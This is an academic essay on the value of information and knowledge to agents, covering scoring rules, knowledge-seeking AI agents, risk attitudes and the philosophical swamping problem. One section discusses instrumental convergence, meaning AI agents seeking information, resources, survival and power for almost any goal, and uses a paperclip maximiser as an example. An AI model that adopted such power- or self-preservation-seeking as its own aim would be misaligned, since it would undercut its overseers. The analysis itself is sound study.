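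The theorem requires the value of belief states to be stable. One way to state such a requirement is as a weaker form of propriety, in which an agent never expects different credences to be more valuable than its own, though it may expect them to be equally valuable. Myrvold supports stability by appealing to diachronic coherence, which is coherence between an agent's attitudes at different times. The agent that scores itself by 1 − |t − c| lacks this stability. It would like to jump from a credence of 0.6 to certainty without learning anything, and after the jump it would regard its old credence as a mistake.

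Myrvold shows that, given stability, free learning can't have negative expected cognitive value. Its total expected utility, including practical benefits, can't be negative either. Suppose an agent's utility is 10 if it wins the prize, plus w times its accuracy. The 60% tip is then worth 0.009w to the agent, and the 80% tip is worth 2 + 0.084w. However much the agent cares about accuracy, this never gives it a reason to refuse information that would help it win.

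The patient with the 30√p term did have such a conflict, and her term isn't stable, because at a credence of 0.6 she would rather have a credence of 1. The p² term is unstable for the same reason, but a patient with that term always welcomes free news. Stability is therefore sufficient but not necessary to ensure that learning has no negative cognitive value.

### Trivial questions and weighted scores

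A plain sum of accuracy scores gives every claim equal weight. If someone is undecided both about whether a jar holds more than a million grains of sand and about whether a lump is malignant, learning either answer adds 0.25 to her expected accuracy. An agent with this utility function and limited time would do better to memorise a telephone directory than to work on one hard problem in medicine. Few people who say they value truth for its own sake mean that they value all truths equally.

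The usual reply is to multiply each question's score by a weight. If every weight is positive, the sum remains strictly proper, because the agent still expects the best score on each question from the credence she actually has. If a question has weight zero, she is indifferent to her accuracy on it. She could give the lump a weight of 1,000 and the sand a weight of 0.001, and free learning would still never lower her expected score.

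The weight on a question has to be the same whichever answer is true. Suppose a patient with a credence of 0.6 that her lump is malignant decides that accuracy matters three times as much if it is malignant. Her expected weighted score is highest at a credence of 0.82, so she has a reason to be more confident than her evidence supports. She can care more about one kind of error without this distortion, but only by using a different strictly proper rule.

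The weights might reflect the agent's curiosity or how useful each answer is likely to be. In the second case, the agent may not value accuracy for itself. In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, Levinstein uses a theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish to connect accuracy with practical success, and argues that the right scoring rule for an agent depends on the decisions she expects to face.

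A betting example shows the connection. An agent cares only about money. Someone will offer it a ticket that pays £1 if the prize is on the left, at a price between £0 and £1, with every price equally likely. The agent buys the ticket if the price is below c, its credence that the prize is on the left. Its average profit is c − c²/2 if the prize is on the left and −c²/2 if the prize is on the right. Each of these is half the agent's Brier accuracy, plus an amount that doesn't depend on c.

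Before the offer, this agent ranks signals about the prize exactly as it would if it wanted accuracy for its own sake. Even the 60% tip is worth nearly half a penny to it. If the seller withdraws the offer, the tip becomes worthless to this agent, but not to one that values accuracy in itself. So a utility for beliefs that has the shape of a scoring rule does not prove that an agent values accuracy in itself.

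### Agents built to seek knowledge

A scoring rule rewards an agent for its credences. Researchers in artificial intelligence have also defined agents whose utility comes from what they observe or learn at each step. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* proposed an agent whose goal is to explore its world entirely, as an alternative to AIXI. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Unlike AIXI, a knowledge-seeking agent doesn't need anyone to supply its rewards. Aslanides's *AIXIjs*, a website of demonstrations, explains that knowledge-seeking agents learn and plan as AIXI does and differ only in their utility functions.

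*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) distinguishes two main types of knowledge-seeking agent. The entropy-seeking agent gets utility from observations it thought improbable. An observation e to which it gave probability P(e) is worth −log₂ P(e) bits. An observation with probability 1/2 is therefore worth 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 is worth 2 bits, and one the agent was sure of is worth nothing. The agent's expected utility is the entropy of the possible observations.

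The information-seeking agent gets utility from changes in its beliefs about which environment it is in. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines it for environments that involve chance. The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior p to the posterior q, Σ q log₂(q/p), over the possible environments. It is zero if an observation leaves those beliefs unchanged.

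The average surprise of an observation is the information the agent expects to gain plus noise, which is the surprise that would remain if the agent already knew its environment. In the table, the unknown environment is the position of the prize. The agent has a credence of 0.6 in the left door and knows that the coin is fair.

| Observation | Average surprise (bits) | Information gained (bits) | Noise (bits) | Gain in expected accuracy |
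|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss of a fair coin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 60% tip | 0.999 | 0.028 | 0.971 | 0.009 |
| 80% tip | 0.990 | 0.268 | 0.722 | 0.084 |
| Look behind the doors | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0 | 0.24 |

The entropy-seeker prefers the coin to either tip, and either tip to seeing where the prize is. The information-seeker and the agent that wants accuracy rank these four options in the reverse order.

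If the coin can be tossed forever, the entropy-seeker never has a reason to stop. The thousandth toss is as unpredictable as the first, so it is worth another bit, while looking behind the doors yields 0.971 bits only once. The information-seeker gets nothing from any toss. If it begins unsure whether the coin is fair or has two heads, with a credence of 0.5 in each, the first toss is worth 0.31 bits to it. Once a tail appears, it knows that the coin is fair, and further tosses are worth nothing to it. If the coin does have two heads, the value of a toss falls toward nothing for both agents as they come to expect heads every time.

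A world without chance has no noise, so average surprise equals expected information. This is why the entropy-seeker can explore well in some settings. Leike and Hutter report that in computable deterministic environments, the values both agents achieve converge to the best possible.

What counts as noise depends on what the agent treats as its environment. Before watching a hundred tosses of a fair coin, an agent might have a single hypothesis, that the coin is fair, or 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely hypotheses, one for each sequence of results. Both sets of hypotheses predict every toss in the same way. But under the second, each toss eliminates half of the remaining hypotheses, so the information-seeker gains one bit per toss and will watch all hundred. The entropy-seeker also learns something when it watches a coin, since it finds out how each toss landed. An information-seeker with the single hypothesis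 ignores those results only because its hypothesis doesn't distinguish between them.

### How the entropy-seeker goes wrong

In *AIXIjs* (2017), the thesis behind the website, Aslanides tested these agents in a simulated grid where the tile next to the agent's starting position emits uniformly random observations. The entropy-seeking agent stopped exploring and watched this tile constantly. So did a variant that uses −P(e) in place of −log P(e). The information-seeking agent ignored the tile and explored the grid normally. Aslanides designed the grid to trap the first two agents, so the experiment illustrates the fault but doesn't show how often it would matter elsewhere.

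Leike and Hutter describe a different failure, which needs no random observations. An agent is in one of two environments and gives each a probability of 0.5. It can take one of two actions:

- Action α produces an observation with probability 0.1. The observation is 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second, so it tells the agent which one it is in.
- Action β produces the observation 0 with probability 0.5 in both environments, so it tells the agent nothing about which one it is in.

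If no observation appears, the environment has ended. The agent adds up the entropy terms for the observations it might get but omits the term for the environment ending. Under α, two observations are possible, each with probability 0.05, so the value is −2 × 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 = 0.432. Under β, only one observation is possible, with probability 0.5, so the value is −0.5 × log₂ 0.5 = 0.5. The agent therefore chooses β and learns nothing.

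This happens because the agent's probabilities under β sum to less than 1. The agent isn't sure that it will see a 0, and it counts this doubt as information it will gain by looking. If it rescales the probabilities of its observations to sum to 1, then α is worth 1 bit and β is worth 0, so it chooses α. Rescaling doesn't stop the agent from preferring coin tosses, because their probabilities already sum to 1.

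Orseau and colleagues prove that the information-seeker learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI generally does not. AIXI learns how well its own strategy will do, but it has no reason to investigate an action that it doesn't expect to increase its reward. Orseau and colleagues also show that the information-seeker avoids inescapable traps, keeping its freedom of action as a means to further knowledge.

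Designers can also use such a function for practical ends. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp, which Leike and Hutter describe, usually pursues reward but switches to seeking information for a while whenever the information it could gain exceeds a threshold. During these phases it acts exactly like an agent that values information for its own sake, although the designer wants it to explore because exploration leads to better rewards later. Leike (2016) explains in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that balancing exploration against reward is hard because exploring gives up immediate rewards and may lead the agent into a trap.

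Information gain is also harder to compute than surprise. An entropy-seeker needs only its predictions, while an information-seeker needs a full set of credences about its environment. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) says that methods based on information gain therefore require a lot of computation and are hard to scale to settings such as Atari games and robotics.

### Having knowledge, gaining it and being surprised

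Suppose one agent comes into existence already certain, and correct, about where the prize is. Another starts with a credence of 0.6 and looks. The accuracy function gives the first agent at least as much utility as the second, because it rewards having accurate credences. The information-seeker's function rewards acquiring accurate credences, so it gives the first agent nothing and the second its gain. The magazine reader's extra 5 is for having the answer, so she would be just as happy to have known it all along.

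Agents that value accuracy and agents that value learning often make the same choices. Suppose an agent's utility at each step is the fall in the entropy of its credences, which on average equals the Kullback–Leibler gain. Over a lifetime, these gains add up to the agent's initial uncertainty minus its final uncertainty. Since the initial uncertainty is fixed, maximising total gains is the same as minimising final uncertainty. The choices can differ if timing matters. An agent that gets utility from being accurate at every moment wants to learn early, while one that adds up its gains without discounting doesn't mind when they arrive.

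Rewarding accuracy also differs from rewarding learning if the agent can forget. The agents in these models remember everything they have observed. But suppose an agent that knows where the prize is could take a drug that returns it to its original credence of 0.6, and could then look again.

- An agent that values accuracy would refuse. If the prize is on the left, its accuracy would fall from 1 to 0.84 until it looked.
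- An agent that counts every change in its uncertainty would gain nothing overall. It would lose 0.971 bits by forgetting and get them back by looking.
- An agent that counts only what it gains from observations would take the drug as often as it could, and would collect 0.971 bits each time.

The third agent might prefer learning, forgetting and relearning one fact a thousand times to learning a hundred different facts once each. It resembles someone who wishes they could forget a favourite detective novel and read it again, though the reader presumably wants the pleasure and this agent wants the learning. An agent that knew everything would have the highest possible utility under the accuracy function, but it could gain no more under the learning function because it would have nothing left to learn.

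New information can change an agent's beliefs and leave it less certain. If the 60% stagehand says "right", the agent's credence in the left door falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Its uncertainty rises by 0.029 bits, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the change in its beliefs, is positive, also about 0.029 bits. The reduction in uncertainty and the divergence agree only on average. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026), which concerns language models that look things up, proves that consistent Bayesian updating never increases expected uncertainty. It attributes actual increases to misleading documents and imperfect updating, but the stagehand's tip shows that a perfect updater can become less certain too.

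The entropy-seeker's utility depends only on how improbable its observations were, so it wants neither to have knowledge nor to gain it. It could forget each coin toss immediately and lose no utility, as long as it still expected the next toss to be unpredictable. In a deterministic world, surprise is a good sign that it is learning, but it pursues surprise even when there is nothing more to learn about how its world works.

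Of these functions, only the accuracy function depends on whether the agent's beliefs are true. A pill that made an agent certain that the prize was behind the left door would remove 0.971 bits of uncertainty whether or not the prize was there. This problem does not arise in the models because they are built on the assumption that agents change their beliefs only through Bayesian updating. The accuracy function does not require this assumption, since the agent expects the pill to lower its score.

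An accurate belief may still fall short of knowledge. If Steve and Yolanda are equally confident that the Yankees are a good team, the accuracy function gives them the same score, even though only Yolanda has good grounds for her confidence.

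## How the answer changes from one utility function to another

Suppose several agents face the two doors, each with a credence of 0.6 that the prize is behind the left one. Before any door opens, a stagehand who is always right offers to tell each agent where the prize is for free. The agents want different things, and a few also have different options. If an agent's utility depends on its beliefs, only the beliefs it holds just before a door opens count.

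| Agent | What its utility counts | Value of knowing in itself | Value as a means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money or paperclip maximiser | 10 for winning the pounds or paperclips | 0 | +4 |
| Pleasure-seeker | Its own pleasure, 10 of which would come from the prize | 0 | +4 |
| Curious maximiser | 10 for winning, plus 5 for knowing where the prize is | +5 | +4 |
| Accuracy-seeker | The Brier accuracy of its credence | +0.24 | 0 |
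| Indifferent agent | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Agent with a master key to both doors | 10 for winning | 0 | 0 |
| Single-fact agent | 5 for knowing where the prize is | +5 | 0 |
| Announcer | 10 if the audience knows where the prize is | 0 | +4 |
| Puzzle-solver | 10 for working out where the prize is by its own effort | 0 (10 if it works out the answer) | −7 |
| Belief-wanter | 10 times its credence in the left door | +4 or −6, averaging 0 | 0 |
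| Ignorance-lover | 10 for winning, minus d for knowing where the prize is | −d | +4 |

The third column comes from changing what the agent knows while holding the rest of the outcome fixed. The fourth comes from comparing how well the agent can do with and without the answer. Each row has its own scale, so the single-fact agent's 5 can't be compared with the money maximiser's 4.

Money, paperclips and pleasure give the same entries because the calculation uses only the fact that winning is worth 10 more than losing. The pleasure-seeker might also enjoy finding out. If that enjoyment is worth 1, the offer is worth 5 to the pleasure-seeker. The extra 1 still belongs in the last column because the pleasure-seeker wants the enjoyment and not the knowledge.

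The indifferent agent and the agent with the master key have identical rows, but the rows would differ if the key were slightly less reliable. If the key had a one-in-ten chance of opening only one door, the answer would be worth 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 to the agent with the key and still nothing to the indifferent agent. An agent that has almost secured its goal therefore still has some use for knowledge.

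An agent can value one fact for itself and another only as a way of learning the first. Suppose the single-fact agent wants to know the year the theatre was built. It would normally get nothing from the offer. But if the prize is a card with that year on it, and knowing the year is worth 10 to the agent, then the location of the prize is worth 4 to it as a means to knowing the year.

The announcer will name a door to an audience that believes whatever it hears. Without the stagehand's answer, the announcer would say "left" and be right 60% of the time. It values the audience's knowledge for itself, but its own knowledge only as a means of informing the audience. If the stagehand told the audience directly, the announcer would have no use for the answer. If the announcer makes the announcement itself, it loses nothing by forgetting the answer afterward. So when we ask whether an agent values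 knowledge in itself, we have to say whose knowledge we mean.

The puzzle-solver has some clues and a 70% chance of working out the answer from them. Hearing the answer first would ruin the attempt and lower its expected utility by 0.7 × 10 = 7. Once it has put in the effort, its utility is 10 higher if it ends up with the answer than if it doesn't, so it doesn't value ignorance. But knowing the answer adds no utility if it heard it from the stagehand. It would welcome a hint that raised its chances to 90%, provided it still counted the solution as its own.

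### An agent that would rather not know

The ignorance-lover gets 10 − d if it accepts the answer and 6 if it doesn't, so it accepts if d is less than 4 and refuses if d is more. With d = 3 it accepts, and an observer might take it for a money maximiser. But the money maximiser would sacrifice up to 4 units of utility for the answer, while the ignorance-lover would sacrifice only 1.

The threshold of 4 depends on the situation as well as on the agent's dislike of knowing. If the prize were worth 1,000, the ignorance-lover would accept unless d were more than 400. If its credence in the left door were 0.9, the threshold would fall to 1. If the right door were locked, the answer would be useless and the agent would refuse it however small d was.

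With d = 6, the agent refuses the full answer but accepts a tip that is correct 80% of the time, because the tip is worth 2 as a means and a credence of 0.86 doesn't amount to knowledge. The agent would do better still if the stagehand opened the correct door out of its sight and sent the prize on, since it would get the full 10 and remain ignorant. A money maximiser wouldn't care whether it heard the answer or let the stagehand choose, but every ignorance-lover would prefer the second. Similarly, a patient who dreads a test result might ask her doctor to act on it without telling her, as long as the treatment wouldn't give the result away.

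### An agent that wants to believe "left"

The belief-wanter's utility is 10 times its credence that the prize is behind the left door, wherever the prize actually is. Like the patient with the linear belief term, the belief-wanter neither gains nor loses on average from an honest signal.

The agent might try asking someone who favours the answer it likes. Suppose its credence that the prize is on the left is 0.6, and it asks a flatterer who always says "left" when the prize is on the left and half the time when it is on the right. The agent will hear "left" 80% of the time. But because it knows the flatterer's habits, "left" raises its credence only to 0.75, while "right" lowers it to 0. Its average credence after asking is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, the same as before. If the flatterer said "left" every time, the agent would learn nothing.

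Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, argues that this failure is general. Someone who would like to believe that they are popular, whether or not it's true, can't investigate in a way that they expect to produce mostly favourable evidence. Salow concludes that "intentionally biased inquiry is impossible".

The belief-wanter gains from slanted evidence only if it won't correct for the slant. For example, it could hire the flatterer to say "left" every time, then take a drug that makes it forget the arrangement and mistake him for an honest stagehand who is right 80% of the time. Hearing "left" would then raise its credence to 0.86, for a gain of about 2.6.

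Another route is open if agents can't always tell what their evidence is. Suppose an agent learns that the prize is on the left whenever it is, but learns nothing when the prize is on the right and can't tell that it has learned nothing. Its credence that the prize is on the left will then rise to 1 or stay at 0.6, for an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. (If it could tell that it had learned nothing, it would conclude that the prize was on the right.) Salow takes the impossibility of biased inquiry as support for the principle that agents can always tell what is and isn't part of their evidence. *Updating for Externalists* argues instead that those who reject this principle should replace conditionalisation with another updating rule, because conditionalisation would let them design experiments that are certain to raise their credence in a claim as high as they like, whether or not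 it is true. Both arguments assume that rational inquiry can't be biased in this way. The belief-wanter doesn't mind inquiring irrationally, so it would use such an experiment if it could find one.

A pill that produced certainty would be simpler, but an agent that also wants the prize won't always take it. Suppose its utility is 10 for winning plus 5 times its credence in the left door. If nobody is offering information, it expects 6 + 3 = 9 without the pill and 6 + 5 = 11 with it, since it will open the left door either way. If the stagehand's answer is available, the agent expects 10 + 3 = 13 by listening. An agent that had taken the pill would be too sure to listen, and would stay at 11. So this agent deceives itself when no information is available, and listens to the stagehand when it can.

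### Attitudes to risk and the price of an answer

Even agents that want only money can put different prices on the same knowledge. Suppose an agent can take a sure £5 or a gamble that pays £10 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. Before choosing, it may pay £c to learn how the gamble will turn out. If the gamble will win, the agent takes it and ends up with 10 − c. If not, it takes the sure sum and ends up with 5 − c. For an agent with utility function u, where u(0) = 0, the highest acceptable price is the c that solves

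0.6·u(10 − c) + 0.4·u(5 − c) = max[u(5), 0.6·u(10)].

A risk-averse agent with utility √x would pay about £2.67, a risk-neutral agent with utility x would pay £2, and a risk-seeking agent with utility x² would pay about £0.65.

The risk-averse agent would otherwise take the sure £5, so the answer lets it try for £10 without the risk of getting nothing. The other two would gamble anyway, so the answer helps them only when the gamble would lose, because they can then take the £5 instead. The agent with utility x² doesn't much mind losing that £5, so it won't pay much to avoid the loss.

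It would be natural to conclude that caution makes people value information more, but changing the sure sum changes the order:

| Sure sum | Price with √x | Price with x | Price with x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| £3 | £2.57 | £1.20 | £0.25 |
| £5 | £2.67 | £2.00 | £0.65 |
| £7 | £1.72 | £1.80 | £1.19 |
| £9 | £0.59 | £0.60 | £0.61 |

When the sure sum is £3, all three agents would gamble without the answer, and the most cautious pays the most for it. When the sure sum is £9, all three would take it, and the most cautious pays the least for the answer. Abbas, Bakır and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of Risk Aversion on the Value of Information in Two-Action Decision Problems*, prove that this pattern holds for any choice between accepting and rejecting an uncertain investment. The more risk-averse of two people puts a lower value on information if both would reject the investment, and a higher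 value on perfect information if both would accept it. The second result need not hold for partial information, such as a report that the return will fall within a certain range.

The agents also disagree about which partial signals are useful. When the alternative is a sure £5, the agent with utility √x takes the gamble only if its credence in winning is above 0.71, while the agent with utility x needs only 0.5. If both start at 0.6, a signal that moves them to either 0.52 or 0.72 is useful only to the first agent, and one that moves them to either 0.48 or 0.68 is useful only to the second. For this reason, neither an increase nor a decrease in risk aversion makes every signal more valuable, except in specially balanced cases, as *Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2022) proves.

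*The Value of Information* (2026) explains that a risk-averse trader in a financial market would pay less for private information than the profit she expects from it, because that profit is uncertain. But if the profit tends to arrive when extra wealth is worth most to her, she may be willing to pay more than a risk-neutral trader would.

### When one agent values every signal more than another

Blackwell's theorem gives the conditions under which one signal is better than another for every agent. Several economists have asked the reverse question of when one decision-maker values every signal more than another decision-maker does, whatever prior they share.

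The comparison needs a common unit. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by two describes the same preferences among gambles, but doubles the value of every signal in units of utility. Whitmeyer shows that if an agent's wealth doesn't affect its attitude to a given gamble, making the agent poorer increases the value of information to it. This increase is in units of utility, and the price the agent would pay in pounds stays the same. The comparison is clearest when one agent faces two decision problems, with utility measured in the same way in both.

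According to Whitmeyer, one decision-maker values every signal at least as much as another if and only if the first one's value function minus the second one's is convex. Raising the prize from 10 to 20 meets this condition, because the difference is the original V-shaped function, which is convex. Adding an option usually does not. Suppose the agent at the doors can also walk away with a sure 8. At a credence of 0.6, the value of the 80% tip falls from 2 to 0.32, because the agent now has a good choice that needs no information. At a credence of 0.9, the value of the same tip rises from 0 to 0.28, because an agent who hears "right" now does better to take the 8.

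Whitmeyer also works out which single new options make every signal at least as valuable as before. For example, a doctor is treating a hand that may have a sprain, a simple fracture or a displaced fracture, and at first she can only apply a cast or do nothing. Adding surgery makes information at least as valuable as before, because surgery replaces only one of her existing choices, and only when she is confident of a displaced fracture. Adding gentle exercises doesn't, because she would prescribe them in many uncertain cases where she used to choose between the cast and doing nothing, so small shifts in her beliefs that used to change her decision no longer do. Removing an agent's useful options can make every signal more valuable only if it removes all of them and leaves a different decision altogether.

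*Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility* (De Lara, 2025) explains what the convexity condition means for the decision. One decision-maker values every signal at least as much as another if and only if the first's problem is equivalent to the second's plus a separate choice, with the utilities from the two choices added together (separable utility). In De Lara's example, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who will choose a starter and a dessert values every piece of information about the restaurant at least as much as a diner who will choose only a starter. A diner who will choose a starter or a dessert, but not both, may value a given piece of information more or less than the starter-only diner does.

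As with the additional bet on the left door, an extra, separate choice can't make information less valuable. The new result is the converse. De Lara's later note, *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable*, gives a short proof:

1. Let f and g be the two value functions. If the first decision-maker values every signal at least as much as the second, then h = f − g is convex.
2. A continuous convex function is the upper edge of the straight lines that lie on or below it.
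3. Each of those lines gives the expected utility of a possible act, so h is itself the value function of some decision problem.
4. Since f = g + h, the first decision-maker is in the same position as one who faces the second one's problem and the problem behind h, and adds up the utilities.

The extra choice need not be presented as a separate one. Suppose the agent at the doors gains a third option, to open the left door and also bet on it, for a total of 20 if the prize is there and −20 if it isn't. The agent would take this option only if its credence that the prize is behind the left door were above 2/3, and it would then have opened that door anyway. Adding the option is therefore equivalent to offering a side bet that adds 10 if the prize is there and subtracts 20 if it isn't. The doctor in Whitmeyer's surgery example likewise decides separately, in effect, whether to upgrade a treatment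 she had already chosen.

However keen an agent is on free signals, its keenness alone can't show that it values knowledge for itself. By De Lara's theorem, if an agent's utility includes a continuous convex belief term, a pure money maximiser given some additional practical choice would value every signal exactly as that agent does. The ticket sold at a random price did this for the Brier score. A bonus for complete certainty, like the curious maximiser's, isn't continuous, but a bet that pays 5 for a correct answer and loses a fortune for a wrong one has nearly the same effect.

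An agent's refusal of free information can be more revealing than its acceptance. When the assumptions of Good's theorem hold, no additional choice gives free information negative value. If we know these assumptions hold, including that nobody else is reacting to what the agent learns and that it trusts its own reasoning, a refusal means that its utility depends on what it believes or how it comes to believe it. The ignorance-lover and the puzzle-solver both fit this description, and we would need to offer them different kinds of information to tell them apart.

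### Is knowledge useful for almost any goal?

Four of the first seven agents in the table have no use for the answer as a means, so the claim that knowledge serves almost any goal needs some care. The claim is familiar from writing about artificial intelligence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) credits Omohundro and Bostrom with the idea that some instrumental goals are "convergent", meaning that they help with a very wide range of final goals. Common examples include information, resources and survival. Some writers state the idea more strongly than others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) quotes Dung, who speaks of "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and Ngo and Bales, who speak of "almost any final goal".

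Tarsney makes the idea precise by drawing an agent's utility function at random, without favouring any outcome over another. The agent then chooses among lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. Applied to the two doors, this method supports the strong version of the claim. The agent can give itself any chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6 without the stagehand's answer, and any chance from 0 to 1 with it. The answer is as useful to an agent that wants to lose as to one that wants to win. Only an agent exactly indifferent between winning and losing gains nothing, and the probability of drawing such an agent is zero.

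Now suppose the agent can instead walk away with a cake. The possible outcomes are then the prize, an empty room and the cake. If the agent's utility function is drawn at random, each outcome has a one-in-three chance of being its favourite. Agents that like the cake best can take it, so the answer is worthless to them. The rest gain from knowing which door leads to what they want. The answer is therefore useful for two-thirds of possible goals, which is most but not almost all of them.

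So the claim depends on two conditions. The agent must be uncertain about something that affects how well its acts will turn out, and what it learns must be able to change which act is best. The agent with a perfect master key fails the second condition even though it doesn't know where the prize is. An agent with a long future and many decisions ahead will usually meet both conditions for some facts, which is the best reason for accepting the claim in practice. But it won't meet them for others, such as the number of grains in a particular jar.

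The usefulness of knowledge also doesn't settle how much of it an agent will pursue. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* makes the same point about power, since an agent with some reason to seek power may not have reason to seek a great deal of it. The money maximiser at the doors would give up at most 4 units of utility for the answer, and nothing for a second copy of it. There also isn't always a fact about which of two options offers more knowledge in general. Tarsney proves that no convergent instrumental goal can rank all of an agent's options. The two stagehands, whose tips are conclusive in opposite directions, illustrate this for information.

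None of this bears on intrinsic value, because the outcomes in the argument don't include what the agent knows. When the outcomes are just winning and losing, a free signal never takes away a lottery, since the agent can ignore what it hears. But if the outcomes include what the agent knows, listening to the stagehand rules out winning without knowing where the prize is. Suppose we draw utilities independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 for four outcomes: winning or losing, with or without that knowledge. An agent that listens can be sure of getting the informed outcome it prefers, while an agent that doesn't listen can get the uninformed outcome it prefers only 60% of the time. About 67% of these agents would listen, and the rest would refuse.

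The practical advantage of knowing is the only reason a majority of the agents listen, since the random draw is as likely to make an agent dislike knowledge as like it. If the agents had no choice of door, half would listen and half would refuse. A paperclip maximiser may spend centuries studying metallurgy because it helps to make paperclips. If it became certain that it could make no more, and that nothing threatened the ones it had, it would trade everything it had learned for one more paperclip.

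## Is knowledge good in itself whatever an agent wants?

Some philosophers would say that the paperclip maximiser gives up something good when it trades all its knowledge for one more paperclip, even though nothing in its utility function favours keeping the knowledge. They think knowledge is valuable for its own sake, whoever has it, and that an agent can fail to notice this.

### What each side means by "valuable"

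People who tie value to utility functions think knowledge is valuable to an agent only if the agent's utility function rewards it or the agent has a use for it. On this view, useless knowledge is worth nothing to the paperclip maximiser. Their opponents accept this but think knowledge also has objective value, which doesn't depend on anyone's desires.

A thing can have both objective and subjective value. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone may want a thing precisely because she believes it is objectively good. If she is wrong, it has only subjective value. So a scholar's sincere belief that knowledge is good no matter who has it doesn't show that it is.

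On the rival view, knowledge can be good in itself even when having it is not best overall. Wrenn, in *Truth is not (very) Intrinsically Valuable*, mentions a traveller who would be better off with a false belief about his flight's departure time, because the plane is going to crash. The value of a true belief could be real but too small to outweigh his life. The encyclopedia distinguishes value that is outweighed from value that disappears. Roger has his dislocated shoulder fixed at a hospital and catches meningitis there. The visit is bad for him overall, but the mended shoulder still counts in its favour. Sylvia has a physical examination every year, but once she becomes immune to every illness a doctor could diagnose, her examinations have no medical value. If knowledge is good for its own sake, even useless knowledge must keep some value, like Roger's mended shoulder and unlike Sylvia's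 later examinations.

The claim that truth is the basic standard for judging beliefs is weaker than the rival view but easy to mistake for it. The philosopher Ernest Sosa, whose position the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *The Value of Knowledge* describes, compares judging beliefs with judging coffee. Taste is the basic standard for coffee, but nobody concludes that tasty coffee is good for its own sake. Similarly, truth may be the basic standard for beliefs even if true beliefs have no value of their own. The paperclip maximiser could agree that a true belief is good as beliefs go and still not want one.

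### The road to Larissa

Plato's *Meno* contains the oldest argument that usefulness can't be the whole value of knowledge. It can be set out in four steps:

1. A traveller with a true belief about the road to Larissa will get there just as surely as one who knows the way.
2. So true belief is as useful as knowledge.
3. Knowledge is more valuable than true belief.
4. So some of the value of knowledge doesn't come from its usefulness.

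Socrates' answer is that knowledge is more stable than true belief. He compares true beliefs to the statues of Daedalus, which stay put only if someone ties them down. If the road to Larissa at first seems to lead the wrong way, a traveller who only guessed the route may lose confidence and turn back, while one who knows it will keep going. Suppose arriving is worth 10, turning back is worth 0, and the guesser has a 30% chance of turning back. Her true belief then gives her an expected utility of 7, and knowledge would give her 10.

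This answer rejects the claim that true belief is always as useful as knowledge. Dogmatists are a problem for it, because they hold on to unsupported beliefs whatever the evidence. A dogmatist who is right about the road will reach Larissa as surely as anyone. The Internet Encyclopedia reports Timothy Williamson's defence that knowledge is more stable than mere true belief in people whose minds are working properly. But a properly working mind may respond to every sudden noise with a firm belief that a predator is nearby. Such beliefs are stable and aid survival, but they are usually false, and even the true ones rest on poor evidence.

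Even if the stability answer succeeds, it explains only why knowledge has extra value for someone who has a use for it, so it gives an agent that will never travel no reason to know the way.

It also leaves unclear what knowledge would add for the traveller who guesses right and doesn't turn back, since her true belief already gets her to Larissa. Linda Zagzebski raises a similar problem for reliabilism, the theory that knowledge is a true belief produced by a reliable process. She argues that a true belief is no better for having come from a reliable process, just as a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a machine that usually makes good coffee. Philosophers call this the swamping problem because the value of having the truth "swamps" the value of the process.

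Dutant (2012), in *The Value and Expected Value of Knowledge*, presents it as a set of claims that can't all be true:

- Knowledge and true belief are good only because of the true beliefs they include or cause.
- Knowing something includes and causes the same true beliefs as merely believing it truly.
- If two states are good only because of what they include or cause, and they include and cause the same good things, then they are equally good.
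- Knowledge is better than true belief.

Dutant borrows an example from Derek Parfit to show why the means can't add value to an end already achieved. Two equally good apples hang in a tree, and only the higher one requires a ladder. The ladder is useful for reaching the higher apple, but that doesn't make the higher apple better to have. Counting the ladder's value as well as the apple's would count the same good twice.

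Different philosophers deny different claims on the list. Alvin Goldman and Erik Olsson deny that knowledge and true belief lead to the same further beliefs. Someone who has used a reliable method will probably be able to use it again, so her knowledge makes further true beliefs more likely. As with stability, this makes the extra value of knowledge instrumental.

Sylvan, in *Veritism Unswamped*, argues that something can derive its value from the value of truth without being a means to truth. Appreciating a beautiful painting, for example, doesn't produce beauty, but it is good because it is a fitting response to something good. Sylvan argues that a belief formed with proper regard for accuracy is likewise a fitting response to the value of accuracy, unlike a lucky guess. This can explain why knowledge is better than true belief without treating it as a better means to truth. But Sylvan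 claims only that accuracy is valuable "from the epistemic point of view", and allows that it may have no value in itself from any other. The argument therefore doesn't show that every agent has a reason to want knowledge.

Dutant rejects the claim that knowledge is better than mere true belief. In Dutant's view, people confuse value with expected value. Believing something has a higher expected value for someone who knows it than for someone who merely believes it truly, but once both have the truth, neither has anything better. Similarly, before the agent at the two doors chooses, a reliable tip is worth more to it than an unreliable one, but if both tips would lead it to the prize, the prize is worth 10 either way.

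According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, J. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis argue that the principle behind the swamping problem leads to a conclusion that is hard to accept. If good grounds add no value to a true belief, they should also add none to a false one. With some other plausible premises, it follows that being justified never makes a belief better.

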